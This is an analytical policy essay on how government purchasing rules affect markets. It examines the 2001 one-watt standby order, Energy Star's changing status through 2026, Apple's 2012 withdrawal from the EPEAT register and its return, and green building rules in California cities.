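Measuring the benefit of sleep mode requires estimating what people would have done without it. Nordman and colleagues estimated that 65 percent of office PCs were switched off at night, and sleep mode saves nothing overnight on those. It could even increase electricity use if people stopped switching off their machines because they expected them to sleep. The few studies with relevant data saw no such change, but they were too small to rule it out. At one company in the 2003 survey, staff were supposed to switch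 off their monitors before leaving, but only 29 percent of the monitors were off and 65 percent were asleep, probably because people took a dark screen to mean the monitor was off.

Forecasts of the programme's savings could be wrong for the same reason. In 1995, before the low rates were widely known, Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab assumed that every machine would have its sleep feature turned on.

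The Californian test came closer to measuring the benefit. Pixley and colleagues gave some of the users a program that showed how long their computer sat idle and encouraged them to turn on sleep. Among users whose computers had not been set to sleep, 59 percent of those given the program turned the feature on, compared with 15 percent of the control group. The program cut energy use by an average of 23.7 percent relative to the control group. All modern desktops can sleep, so the saving came from getting people to use a feature they already had. Even so, among computers with sleep turned on, more than half had it blocked at least once, and 27 percent sat idle for much longer than their settings should have allowed.

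## The 2001 one-watt standby order and the durability of purchasing rules

Standby power is the electricity a device draws when its owner has turned it off or isn't using it for its main purpose. A television waiting for its remote control's signal draws standby power, as do many devices with a digital display or an external power supply. Harris and colleagues put the typical draw at 3 to 5 watts, though some devices used more than 20. Homes contain many such devices drawing power for most of the year, so standby accounted for up to 10 percent of household electricity. Unlike sleep mode, low standby power saves electricity without anyone having to turn on a setting.

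In 1997 Alan Meier, a researcher at Berkeley Lab, proposed a standby power limit of 1 watt for all kinds of device. He suggested applying it from 2010, so that manufacturers could make the change during their normal redesigns. In 2001 a power-supply manufacturer with close ties to the administration showed President Bush an exhibit of how much standby electricity familiar products used, and Bush told his staff to develop a voluntary programme. Members of both houses of Congress introduced bills for mandatory limits the same year, but these had not become law when Harris and colleagues wrote in 2003.

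Executive Order 13221 of July 31, 2001, *Energy Efficient Standby Power Devices* (Bush, 2001), required agencies buying ordinary commercial products with a standby function to choose ones that used no more than 1 watt in standby. If there were none, agencies had to buy the products that used the least standby power. Both requirements applied only where the choice was practicable, paid for itself over the product's life and did not make the product less useful.

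### Turning the order into a shopping list

The Department of Energy's Federal Energy Management Program (FEMP), which had to work out what the order meant in practice, first proposed to define standby as the state in which a product is "switched off or not performing its primary purpose". After several rounds of discussion with industry, it settled on the lowest power a product uses while plugged in. This gave FEMP a single test for all products, very close to a draft international method, and manufacturers agreed to use it. But a fax machine with a switch that cut the power completely counted as using no standby power, even if its owner left it on all year to receive faxes.

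FEMP then narrowed a list of 52 product types to 20. It looked for mass-produced equipment that agencies bought or used in large numbers, that typically drew more than 1 watt on standby, and that manufacturers could improve cheaply. Much of this was guesswork because little data existed on what agencies bought. FEMP left out computer speakers because they already drew little power, and cordless phones because agencies bought few of them.

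Federal buyers also needed to know which models complied, but manufacturers rarely published standby figures. FEMP set up a public online database and asked manufacturers to submit their own measurements. The database held 80 products from 6 manufacturers at the start of 2002 and nearly 1,500 from 27 a year later. FEMP hoped that companies would compete once customers could see models ranked by standby power.

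The growth shows that manufacturers were willing to report, but it reveals little about how many had changed their products, because a model that had met the limit for years counted the same as one redesigned in response to the order. Almost as many models in the database also exceeded FEMP's recommended levels as met them.

FEMP set those levels last, starting from 1 watt for each product type. If at least three suppliers offered models at that level with the features agencies needed, FEMP recommended 1 watt. Otherwise it considered 2 watts, and so on. The limit was 1 watt for laptops and printers, 2 for monitors, 3 for desktops and 4 for fax machines. In a few cases FEMP chose a level that too few products met yet, but gave manufacturers 6 to 12 months' notice. By 2014 the limit for desktops was down to 1 watt, according to *Evolution of Energy Efficiency Programs Over Time* (Payne, Cheung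 and Fisher, 2014), a Berkeley Lab review of the programme.

### The forecast savings

Harris and colleagues estimated that cutting standby power typically cost $0 to $1 per device, and they found no systematic difference in shop prices. Manufacturers could often make the cut by using a "switch-mode" power supply, which was also smaller and lighter. The same unit could run on different countries' voltages, so a company needed to stock fewer versions. Some manufacturers would have had reason to switch without any federal order.

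The estimated saving was 3 watts per device, or about $10 over six years, which assumes the device is on standby almost all the time. If it is on standby 60 percent of the time, as Harris and colleagues assumed in their national forecast, 3 watts comes to about 16 kilowatt-hours a year, worth less than $6 over six years at the price agencies paid. That saving is still more than five times the highest typical cost.

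At that cost, a separate low-standby model for the government would have made as little sense as a separate Energy Star model in 1993. Dell said it would design its mainstream desktops to use less than 1 watt, when FEMP was asking for only 3. The company's vice president for government relations said the change responded to the federal standards and would benefit customers throughout the world. This is the most direct evidence of spillover from the order, because a named manufacturer cited the order as its reason for changing what everyone could buy. But Dell's statement was a promise, and the company had an interest in pleasing an important customer.

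Harris and colleagues forecast yearly savings of 230 gigawatt-hours for agencies and nearly 4,000 nationwide. They assumed that agencies' compliance would rise from 20 to 80 percent over five years, and that spillover would rise from 10 to 50 percent of the wider market. They called their inputs "judgmental estimates".

If compliance and spillover rise steadily over the five years, they average 50 percent and 30 percent respectively. Harris and colleagues assumed that agencies bought 5 percent of office equipment, so compliant federal purchases would average 2.5 percent of all sales. Spillover, at 30 percent, would be twelve times as large. The forecast savings for desktop computers have the same ratio, with 56 gigawatt-hours saved by agencies and 671 nationwide. The large national saving therefore follows from the assumed spillover and is not evidence that spillover occurred.

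Payne and colleagues could not assess whether the order had affected the rest of the market, because FEMP had come to depend on Energy Star's data, which covered only labelled products. Collecting figures from manufacturers was expensive, and GAO's undercover test of Energy Star had made officials wary of relying on such figures. Payne and colleagues did write that the order had led manufacturers to adjust their products, but they gave no before-and-after measurements.

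It was also unclear how well agencies complied. FEMP had no budget to audit their purchases and little authority to enforce the rule. At first it assumed buyers would comply once they had a list of suitable products. Later it got the government's online shop to mark those products with an icon and warn anyone about to buy something else. It also began checking larger contract notices for the standby requirement and offered to help agencies that had left it out.

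### From purchasing to mandatory limits

Other governments were working on standby power too. The European Commission had reached a voluntary agreement with industry on televisions and video recorders in 1997. Japan's government agreed with manufacturers on informal but "quasi-regulatory" guidance that aimed for 1 watt in many products by 2003.

The European Union then made its limits compulsory. From 2010, Regulation 1275/2008 limited a wide range of household and office equipment sold there to 1 watt when off or on standby, or 2 watts if it showed a display on standby, and it halved these limits in 2013. In the United States, the Department of Energy decided to include standby power in its tests for some household appliances, and the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 required it to count standby power in new appliance standards from mid-2010.

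The American order may have helped by showing that large manufacturers could meet a 1-watt limit cheaply and by getting them used to a common test. But Meier had proposed the limit before the order, and Europe was already moving towards its own rules. As with Energy Star, pressure from abroad makes the order's separate effect hard to measure, because a manufacturer that used the same power supply everywhere had to meet the European limits anyway.

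Dell had good reason to please federal buyers, but a manufacturer of cheap DVD players that sold nothing to the government could ignore the order. Harris and colleagues assumed that agencies bought only 0.5 percent of such consumer electronics. A manufacturer that sold in Europe would still have to meet the European limits.

### Which purchasing duties survived 2025

Harris and colleagues thought federal demand could give manufacturers a safe first market for low-standby products if they saw the commitment as "firm, credible, and sustained". Suppose a redesign costs $1 million and adds $200,000 a year in profit from federal sales. It takes five years to pay for itself, so a company that expects the next president to cancel the rule after four has little reason to start. Standby power was so cheap to reduce that doubts about whether the rule would last hardly mattered, but for a costly practice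 such doubts could decide whether suppliers respond at all.

Presidents sometimes cancel their predecessors' orders. In 1999 President Clinton told agencies to choose Energy Star and other efficient products as part of a broader order on federal energy use. President Bush revoked that order in January 2007, according to notes to the US Code republished by the trade website CustomsMobile.

Congress has since written both the duty to buy Energy Star products and the standby duty into statute. Under the United States Code's *Federal procurement of energy efficient products* (2014), agencies must buy products that either have the Energy Star label or are in the most efficient quarter of their category, a requirement Congress enacted in 2005. An agency head can make an exception by finding in writing that no suitable product is reasonably available or that none would pay for itself. Congress added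 the standby duty in 2007, in nearly the same words as Bush's order. Payne and colleagues note that federal officials give more weight to a statute than to an order, partly because a statute is harder to reverse.

In Executive Order 14057 (2021), President Biden told agencies to use their purchases to build markets for sustainable products. A 2024 rule expanded Part 23 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the environmental part of the government's purchasing rulebook. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The following month, the Department of Commerce's *Attachment A– Deviation to FAR Text* (2025) removed the duties that depended on the order and kept those required by statute.

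| What agencies had to buy | Legal basis | After the 2025 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Star or equally efficient products | Statute, 2005 | Kept |
| Devices with low standby power | Order, 2001; statute, 2007 | Kept |
| Products with recycled content | Statute | Kept |
| Products made from plants and other biological materials | Statute | Kept |
| Safer substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals | Statute | Kept |
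| Water-efficient products with EPA's WaterSense label | Order, 2021 | Removed |
| Cleaning and other chemical products with EPA's Safer Choice label | Order, 2021 | Removed |
| Products meeting other environmental labels and standards recommended by EPA | Order, 2021 | Removed |

*Main federal green purchasing duties in Part 23*

On October 9, 2025, the council in charge of the regulation published a complete rewrite of Part 23. *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025) describes the wider project as removing "non-statutory and non-essential content". The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the same five statutory categories and explicitly defines low-standby devices as sustainable products. It drops the phrase "to foster markets for sustainable products and services", which was part of Part 23's stated scope at the start of 2025. Agencies still have to buy the products, but influencing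 other buyers is no longer a stated aim.

The rewrite took effect through "deviations", which let agencies depart from the published regulation before it is formally changed. Agencies generally had 30 days to issue their own deviation after the council released each part, according to *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* by the law firm Wiley. The formal code changes more slowly. A July 2026 copy, CustomsMobile's *Environment, Sustainable Acquisition, and Material Safety*, still had a section under its pre-rewrite name, "Sustainable Products and Services".

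The split between statutes and orders is clean partly because officials set out to keep only what the law required. The remaining duties could still be removed, since the rewrite comes with a note that the administration will recommend changes to statutes that conflict with its purchasing goals.

A duty can also remain in law while the government does less to carry it out. The standby requirement applies only to products on a list that the Department of Energy must compile, and agencies need that list kept current. Congress cut FEMP's funding by more than 40 percent for 2026, according to Facilities Dive, a trade publication for building managers. The Energy Star duty also depends on a working labelling programme, which the administration tried to end in 2025.

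### How Energy Star survived

In May 2025 the administration proposed abolishing the EPA office that ran Energy Star and sought to end the programme's funding. More than 1,200 organisations, including appliance manufacturers, energy management companies and installers of heating and cooling systems, lobbied Congress to save it (Facilities Dive). Many of them had more at stake than federal sales. Owners of about a quarter of US commercial building space track their energy use with Energy Star's free online tool, and seven states and 48 local governments base building requirements on it.

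Congress gave the programme at least $33 million for the 2026 financial year, in a bill that President Trump signed on January 23. This was slightly more than the $32 million it received in 2024, but Congress had never before set a minimum. *ENERGY STAR at the Crossroads* (Reott, 2026), written for the Alliance to Save Energy, estimates that the budget would be about $85 million if it had kept up with inflation. The programme had also lost many experienced staff in 2025 through buyouts, early retirement and layoffs.

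The administration then moved Energy Star instead of closing it. Under EPA and DOE's *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR® Program* (2026), the Department of Energy became the lead agency on March 3. The agreement runs for ten years, but it isn't binding and either agency can leave with a year's notice. A month later the administration again proposed abolishing Energy Star's former office at EPA, but this no longer threatened the programme, which had moved to another EPA office and was leaving the agency.

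Industry groups welcomed Energy Star's move to the Department of Energy. The head of the appliance manufacturers' association told Utility Dive that the department already ran the mandatory efficiency standards on which Energy Star's appliance specifications are based. EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, had previously spoken of either moving the programme to the department or privatising it, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Popular Energy Star Program Moved to Energy Department* (2026).

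The agencies were supposed to agree on a transition plan within 90 days, but released it on August 28, almost three months late. EPA says the full transfer, including computer systems and databases, should be complete by July 2027. ASA's *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026) reports that the department will also take over the trademark and the agreements covering the label's use in countries such as Canada and Japan.

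The funding may be harder to move. Congress gave the 2026 money to EPA, and Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE’s Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* notes that the March agreement doesn't specify whether or how that money will move with the programme. For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee proposed about $33 million, again through EPA. The Senate had not released its bill when ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins* was published.

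Mandatory standards have also been challenged. In June 2026 the Department of Energy proposed a rule to "permanently end" what it called appliance mandates (*Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*, 2026). A consumer advocate called the proposal an "obstacle course of restrictions" that would bog down the standards programme (Walton, *DOE wants to 'permanently end' appliance efficiency requirements*, 2026). By September the Senate was considering a bill that could block new standards and repeal old ones (Dalban, *A New Bill Could Help Obstruct Future Energy Efficiency Standards*, 2026).

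The department has still enforced some existing standards. On the day it took over Energy Star, it sued the air-conditioner manufacturer Friedrich to collect a penalty for selling equipment without the required tests and certification. It said complaints from American manufacturers had prompted the case.

Manufacturers also objected to part of the June proposal. They liked the prospect of a more predictable process for setting standards, but did not want the changes to apply to standards that were already final (Walton 2026, *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*). A company that has redesigned its products to meet a standard may lose out if the government drops that standard, because competitors can then sell cheaper, less efficient models.

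## Apple's withdrawal from the EPEAT register in 2012

The Energy Star and standby rules were so cheap to meet that few manufacturers had a reason to resist them. Apple, however, rejected a federal purchasing condition in June 2012 by removing its computers and monitors from EPEAT, the register federal agencies had to buy from. It put them back about two weeks later, but this looks like only a partial win for public purchasing, because Apple returned with a disputed new laptop listed at the highest rating.

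### How the register worked

EPEAT, short for Electronic Product Environmental Assessment Tool, is a public list of electronics that meet an environmental standard. It opened in July 2006 with desktops, laptops and monitors. Its criteria cover energy use, toxic materials, packaging, product life and ease of recycling, so it is much broader than Energy Star.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, published the EPEAT criteria in April 2006. Manufacturers, government buyers, recyclers and academics all took part in the system, and Apple helped create the standard, according to *Apple working to "refresh" the green PC standards it dropped* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2012). A nonprofit, the Green Electronics Council, ran the register. An EPA grant paid for its launch and manufacturers' fees then funded it, according to *San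 Francisco sours on Apple computers* (AFP, 2012).

A product that met all the required criteria earned Bronze. Silver also required meeting half of the optional criteria, and Gold required meeting three quarters of them. Manufacturers rated their own products, and EPEAT listed the products before checking the ratings. EPEAT could later investigate a product and remove it, but until then a false rating could stay on the register, much as false Energy Star certifications could go uncorrected before 2011.

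In January 2007 President Bush ordered agencies to meet at least 95 percent of their electronics needs with EPEAT-registered products, wherever EPEAT had a standard for the product. A Bronze rating was enough, though official guidance encouraged agencies to aim for Silver. *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2006–030, Electronic Products Environmental Assessment Tool (EPEAT)* (Federal Register, 2007), the rule that implemented the order, let agencies make exceptions, for example when no registered product met their needs. Exceptions were supposed to stay within 5 percent of spending on such equipment. A manufacturer that left the register could therefore compete only for the small share of federal purchases allowed as exceptions.

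### Apple's exit and return

In June 2012 Apple released a MacBook Pro with a high-resolution "Retina" display, a very thin case and a glued-in battery. iFixit, which publishes repair guides and sells tools, took one apart and found it very hard to repair or recycle. Late that month Apple told EPEAT to remove all 39 of its products and said it would stop submitting new ones, according to the Associated Press's *Apple pulls out of environmental ratings registry* (2012). EPEAT's chief executive, Robert Frisbee, said Apple had explained that its "design direction" no longer fitted EPEAT's requirements (CRN's *Apple Removes 'Green' EPEAT Label On Macs, Faces Backlash In San Francisco*).

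On July 9 San Francisco's environment department said it would tell all 50 city agencies that Macs no longer qualified for purchase with city money. Agencies could ask for a waiver, but the city's chief information officer called that process "long" and "onerous", according to MacRumors' *San Francisco to Block Most Municipal Mac Purchases Following Apple's EPEAT Withdrawal*. Apple at first defended its withdrawal, pointing out that its products met the latest Energy Star specification and claiming that they did better than rivals in areas EPEAT didn't measure. On July 12 the city softened its language, telling AFP that there was "no ban or boycott" and that its letters to agencies would only remind them of the existing policy.

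Apple gave in the next day. Bob Mansfield, its head of hardware engineering, wrote in an open letter that "many loyal Apple customers" had been disappointed and that leaving was "a mistake" (CRN's *Apple Re-Registers With EPEAT, Says Leaving Was 'A Mistake'*). Apple put the 39 products back on the register and added the Retina MacBook Pro, which had never been on it.

### What Apple stood to lose

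San Francisco's own purchases can't have mattered. The city had 500 to 700 Macs, or 1 to 2 percent of its computers, and spent roughly $45,000 on Macs and iPads in 2010, the latest year with figures. Its rule didn't cover iPads. Apple (2012) reported revenue of $35.0 billion for the quarter in which it withdrew, or about $45,000 every ten seconds.

The federal government was a much bigger customer, though still a minor one for Apple. Dell, which had similar revenue at the time, depended far more on federal purchases.

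| Buyer and products | Spending, about 2010 | Share of the seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, Macs and iPads | $45,000 | 0.00007% |
| Federal government, Apple products | $50.8 million | 0.08% |
| Federal government, Dell products | $1.9 billion | 3% |

The Mac Observer's *Surprise* gives a higher estimate of Apple's federal sales, about $200 million in hardware and services, or some 1.8 percent of the Macs it sold. Even that is small compared with Apple's total revenue of $156.5 billion in the 2012 financial year, according to Fortune's *By the numbers Apple's fiscal 2012 annual report* (2012).

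Together, universities and private companies may have had more at stake. In a 2010 survey of the 300 American universities with the largest endowments, 222 asked their IT departments to prefer EPEAT products and about 70 required them. Ford, HSBC and the health care company Kaiser Permanente also had requirements. 9to5Mac took these figures from the *Wall Street Journal*, which got them from an interested party, EPEAT's head of outreach. They suggest that a federal purchasing condition had become common among buyers it didn't bind, but don't show how many of those buyers were copying the government.

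Apple's accounts don't show how much these customers bought. The company's *Form 10-K* for 2011 divides the business into regions and Apple's own shops, so schools and agencies are grouped with all other buyers. It does report that no single customer accounted for more than 10 percent of sales.

### Why Apple came back

Lost federal sales are a weak explanation for the timing of Apple's return. The 95 percent rule was five years old and Apple was helping to revise the standard behind it, so the company presumably knew about the rule when it left. The public reaction was new in July. A city had said it would enforce its policy, and Cornell University and the University of California, Berkeley were reconsidering their Apple purchases (Channel Futures' *Discontent Swells as Apple Ditches EPEAT Green Certification*). Michigan Public's *Apple's Change Of Heart On Green Certification* (2012) reports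 that Apple phoned EPEAT about rejoining a couple of days before announcing its return. Industry analysts cited there expected little financial damage, but the episode had clearly hurt Apple's reputation.

Mansfield's letter also attributed the reversal to customers' disappointment. A company has a strong incentive to explain a reversal that way, and "customers" could include a university threatening to cancel an order. Apple may also have expected institutions to make exceptions for its products. If so, San Francisco's response gave it reason to worry that much larger buyers would refuse too. The effects of the purchasing rules and the bad publicity are hard to separate, because a city's refusal to buy Macs made an obscure register newsworthy.

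Returning also required very little of Apple. All 39 products still met the criteria (Elmer-DeWitt, 2012, *Stop the presses! Apple admits it made a mistake*), so Apple didn't have to redesign anything. The only possible cost was the register's annual fees. Members of an investors' forum made the unconfirmed claim that Apple's fees came to several million dollars a year and were due on July 1, which would also help explain why Apple left when it did.

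Suppose the claim was right. At the 42.8 percent gross margin Apple reported that summer, federal sales of $50.8 million would bring in about $22 million a year before overheads. Some of those sales were of products EPEAT didn't cover, and agencies would have kept buying some Macs under exceptions. But losing only a fraction of the $22 million would have cost Apple more than the fees. A buyer that accounts for less than a tenth of a percent of a company's revenue can get what it wants if that costs the company almost nothing.

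Apple's withdrawal looks odd because it could have kept the 39 older products on the register and not submitted the new laptop. It never explained why it withdrew them all instead. It may have been protesting against a standard it considered out of date, or someone at Apple may have misjudged how many buyers cared.

### The dispute over the glued-in battery

Apple listed all four versions of the Retina MacBook Pro as Gold on July 13. The Electronics TakeBack Coalition, which campaigns for recycling, doubted that they qualified at any level. Its coordinator, Barbara Kyle, argued that they failed two required criteria (quoted in Elmer-DeWitt, 2012, *How did the new MacBook Pros get Gold-level green ratings?*). One required that a single person be able to remove the outer case easily with commonly available tools, but half of this laptop's case was stuck to the batteries. The other required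 that batteries and other hazardous components be safe and easy to remove, but iFixit's staff had not managed to remove the batteries without causing a leak. Every tier included all the required criteria, so failing either one would have meant no rating.

Frisbee had taken much the same view before Apple rejoined the register. He said the laptop wouldn't qualify, because gluing the battery to the case made both impossible to recycle.

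EPEAT then reviewed the small, light laptops on its register and found unresolved questions about five of them, made by Apple, Lenovo, Samsung and Toshiba. iFixit's co-founder Kyle Wiens later confirmed that the 15-inch Retina MacBook Pro was one of the five (MacRumors' *EPEAT Verifies Retina MacBook Pro Eligibility for Environmental Registry* (2012)). A laboratory bought all five on the open market and took them apart using the manufacturers' instructions. Each laptop took less than 20 minutes, and removing the batteries took between 30 seconds and two minutes. The laboratory's staff were not trained recyclers, who would probably have been faster.

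On October 12 EPEAT announced that all five had passed. Engadget's *Apple, other thin laptop makers pass latest round of EPEAT tests* (2012) reproduces the announcement, which also explains how EPEAT's panel of outside experts had interpreted the standard:

- A tool was "commonly available" if anyone could buy it on the open market and it was not proprietary. Wiens complained that this let in special screwdrivers for the unusual screws Apple used.
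- A laptop counted as upgradable if it had an external port for adding capacity. An owner who couldn't replace the memory or storage could still plug in a USB drive.
- The panel declined to set limits for "easy and safe" disassembly, and said manufacturers had to demonstrate it in practice.

EPEAT also dropped its earlier objection to the glued battery, according to *EPEAT certifies controversial MacBook Pro* (2012).

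### Whether Apple or the standard gave way

Wiens called the decision "greenwashing", and Greenpeace predicted less recycling and more electronic waste. The Next Web's *The EPEAT caves on repairability, gives Retina MacBook Pro a Gold rating* (2012) concluded that Apple had got the rules changed.

That claim goes too far on upgrades. The written standard already listed USB ports as a way to extend a computer, and EPEAT replied that it had no authority to fail a product that met the explicit terms (MacRumors' *EPEAT Defends Verification of Ultrathin Notebooks for Environmental Registry* (2012)). It added that the disassembly criteria were about recycling and did not cover repair, which was iFixit's main concern. The ruling also helped three of Apple's competitors.

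The battery is harder to judge because "easily" could mean many things and the panel refused to define it, so the decision depended on the laboratory's times. A time of two minutes is good evidence that a person with Apple's instructions could get the battery out. It is weaker evidence about a recycling plant, where workers may not have the instructions, and it doesn't show how much of the glue-covered case and battery a recycler could then recover.

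There were reasons to suspect that EPEAT was accommodating Apple. It depended on manufacturers' fees, and Apple had just shown that a major manufacturer could leave. Wiens said that computer companies had dominated the group that voted on the previous version of the standard, and Apple's letter of return had made clear that it wanted the standard to reward the kind of progress Apple was making. None of this proves that Apple influenced the ruling, and EPEAT might have interpreted the wording the same way for a smaller company.

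Still, there is no sign that Apple changed the laptop. It relisted products that already qualified, and EPEAT's panel interpreted an ambiguous standard in a way that allowed the new design. Unlike a registration fee, a removable battery would have affected every customer, most of whom were not bound by an EPEAT purchasing rule and may have preferred a thinner machine. The purchasing rules helped bring Apple back to the register, but the panel's ruling made a redesign unnecessary, so the case doesn't show whether the rules could have made Apple accept one it didn't want.

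A Gold rating didn't set a computer apart by then anyway. Apple had Gold ratings for all its listed products, but so did Samsung for 68 percent of its own, Dell for 57 percent and HP for 47 percent, according to The Next Web's *Apple and the EPEAT, sitting in a tree…* (2012). A search of the register the following May found these numbers of products, as reported in Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; EPEAT Items* (2014):

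| Product | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Gold share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and monitors | 52 | 793 | 1,528 | 64% |
| Printers, copiers and similar | 202 | 128 | 16 | 5% |

The register had only just added printers, under criteria finished in 2012, while most of the thinking behind the computer criteria dated from 2006. The IEEE had been slow to start revising the computer standard because the same people were busy writing standards for other equipment. EPEAT regarded the spread of Gold as a success, since no computer had qualified for Gold in the register's first year and manufacturers had gradually built the criteria into their designs. That is plausible, but the spread of Gold also meant that the federal minimum of Bronze required nothing extra of 98 percent of the listed computers.

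The federal requirement later weakened. A 2015 presidential order on sustainability left EPEAT out, and the White House said it wanted to avoid endorsing any particular non-federal label. Mark Schaffer, who helped write the standard, blamed pressure from manufacturers who found its checks inconvenient (iFixit's *Feds Dump EPEAT*). The purchasing regulation still contained the requirement, and EPA (2016) still told agencies that it applied to all purchases. But no statute specifically required it, so the 2025 rewrite of the purchasing rules removed it. Federal agencies can now buy computers that are not on the register, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Moves Forward with Rollback of Sustainable Procurement Language in FAR*.

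## Green building rules in California cities

The computer cases had no unaffected market to serve as a comparison. City building rules allow a better comparison, because one city can require its own buildings to be green while a similar city does not. Simcoe and Toffel used such differences within California to test whether private developers respond to a purchasing rule that doesn't bind them.

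### What the cities required

The rules mostly relied on LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a building rating that the nonprofit US Green Building Council launched in 1998. A project earns points in eight categories, including energy, water, materials and location, and the total determines whether it is rated certified, silver, gold or platinum. Some points are cheap to earn, such as those for bike racks, while others require cleaning up a polluted site. A developer registers the project at the start to declare an intention to certify it, and receives the certificate only after construction.

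Fees come to about $2,500. The extra design work and paperwork cost roughly $30,000 for a median project of 50,000 square feet, not counting any added cost for materials. But several studies found that certified buildings could charge 3 to 5 percent more rent.

The Council also accredits architects, engineers and contractors as LEED Accredited Professionals if they pass an exam, which cost about $350 in 2004. Simcoe and Toffel counted these professionals partly as a proxy for other specialised supplies that are harder to observe, such as distributors' stocks of green materials.

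By 2008, 40 California cities had some kind of green building policy. Of the 155 American cities with such policies, 87 percent had a rule for the city's own projects, and 90 percent of those rules named LEED. In 2005, for example, Irvine required LEED certification for new public buildings over 5,000 square feet, while Santa Cruz required LEED Silver for those of any size. Most rules covered only new construction and excluded buildings the city rented. Seven cities also set requirements for private developers, so Simcoe and Toffel did not count them among the adopting cities.

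### Finding comparable cities

The data covered 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopted a rule had an average of 144,000 residents, compared with 25,000 in the other cities. The Toyota Prius, an early hybrid car, was nearly twice as common in the cities that adopted a rule.

To allow for these differences, Simcoe and Toffel sorted cities into bands by population and the Prius's share of registered cars. They kept only bands containing both adopting and non-adopting cities, and weighted the controls so that both groups had the same mix of bands. This left 26 adopting cities and 180 controls. Los Angeles, San Diego, San Jose and San Francisco dropped out because no other city was large enough to match them.

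The two groups also looked similar on measures the researchers hadn't used for matching, such as education and solar installations. Adopting cities did average more new non-residential buildings between 2003 and 2007, at 140 compared with 110 in the control cities. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 26 adopting cities, even a large difference can be insignificant. The main estimates adjust for this difference.

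A second comparison used cities that had no rule but bordered a city that did. Simcoe and Toffel matched 80 of these neighbours to 291 controls, using income and environmental voting as well as size and Prius share. A council that wants green public buildings may also speed up permits for green private ones, but it can't issue permits in the next town, so this comparison helps to rule out faster permitting as an explanation.

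### More private projects, in both groups

Each year that a city had a green building rule was associated with 2.1 more private LEED registrations and 0.56 more government registrations by 2008, or nearly four additional private projects for every additional public one. In neighbouring cities, the private increase was only 0.15 a year. That comes to about 12 projects a year across all 80 neighbours, compared with about 55 across the 26 adopting cities.

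| Outcome | Cities | Extra per year with a rule | Average total per city, 2001–08 | Added to the annual number each year after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private LEED registrations | Adopting | 2.1 | 7.4 | 1.13 (not significant) |
| Private LEED registrations | Neighbouring | 0.15 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Accredited professionals | Adopting | 9.2 (weakly significant) | 40.8 | 3.63 (not significant) |
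| Accredited professionals | Neighbouring | 0.7 | 7.2 | 0.24 |

*Simcoe and Toffel's estimates, compared with matched controls*

Simcoe and Toffel call the 2.1 extra registrations a 30 percent increase, and the 0.15 a 12 percent increase. Both percentages divide a yearly effect by an average eight-year total, so they understate the increase that the estimates imply. By 2008, the average adopting city had had a rule for a little over three years. At 2.1 a year, that implies about seven extra private projects, close to the eight-year average of 7.4. This fits NBER's summary of an earlier version of the paper, *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), which reports that LEED spread nearly twice as fast in adopting cities.

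The table's third column compares cities' totals in 2008, so it would also include any lead that adopting cities already had in 2001. The last column comes from a before-and-after comparison, a variant of difference-in-differences, which removes such lasting differences and tests whether annual numbers grew faster once a rule was in place.

For adopting cities, annual private registrations rose by an extra 1.13 each year, but the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 2.6. The estimates for neighbours were much smaller but statistically significant, partly because the sample was larger. However, when Simcoe and Toffel allowed for a one-off change at adoption as well as a change in growth, neighbours' registrations dipped first and then rose faster.

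The before-and-after evidence is therefore strongest for the smallest effect. The large effect in adopting cities is plausible, and it became statistically significant without the matching weights, but the estimate of 2.1 depends on how well the controls show what adopting cities would have done anyway.

### Why suppliers may have been the link

A city rule could have worked by raising awareness, lowering prices or helping developers and suppliers coordinate. Simcoe and Toffel had no data on prices or on what developers knew, so they looked for the patterns each explanation would produce.

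If the rules worked by making people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in cities whose residents already wanted green buildings. The researchers found no stronger response in cities with more Priuses, more college graduates or more support for environmental ballot measures. But the estimates for adopting cities are too imprecise to rule out a considerably stronger response in better-educated ones. In one alternative calculation, which measured registrations relative to new construction, cities with many Priuses did respond more.

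If existing suppliers had cut prices because of scale, practice or new competition, the rules' effect should have been largest in small markets, where suppliers had the most room to improve. Large cities would already have had enough private demand to support efficient, competing firms. In five of six tests, market size made no significant difference to the growth in accredited professionals. In the sixth, the effect was larger in bigger markets. This is indirect evidence against price cuts.

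The two remaining explanations were that new suppliers entered the market and that a deadlock was broken. The growth in accredited professionals is direct evidence of entry. Architects in cities that adopted the rules passed the accreditation exam in greater numbers, as did some in neighboring cities. The deadlock explanation also requires developers and professionals to respond to each other.

A correlation between the two can't establish this, because a fashion for green building would increase both. Simcoe and Toffel needed an instrumental variable, something that changed the number of professionals near a city without otherwise affecting its developers. They used rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away. Building professionals work over long distances (the median site was 28 miles from the office of its architect or main contractor), so a rule in one of those cities could lead a professional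 near the original city to take the exam.

They applied this approach to 244 cities without a rule. Doubling the number of accredited professionals within 25 miles produced about 0.4 more private registrations per city by 2008. To measure the effect of registrations on the number of accredited professionals, they used the amount of new construction, controlling for city population, as the outside influence on registrations. Each private registration produced about three more accredited professionals in the same city.

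Simcoe and Toffel acknowledge that a deadlock requires both effects to be positive, but that finding both doesn't prove there was one. Their method also assumes that distant cities' rules affect local developers only through professionals. That assumption would be wrong if a developer learned LEED on a project in the distant city, or if a whole region was turning greener at once. The coordination explanation is the best supported of those they tested, though nobody has observed developers and architects waiting for each other.

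### Other explanations for the difference

Cities choose whether to adopt a rule, and the matching can only account for differences the researchers measured. *Green American City*, a study of how green construction spread among American cities, found that municipal policies followed earlier adoption by individual organisations, especially nonprofits. Two cities with the same population and the same number of Priuses could still differ in how many early-adopting organisations they had.

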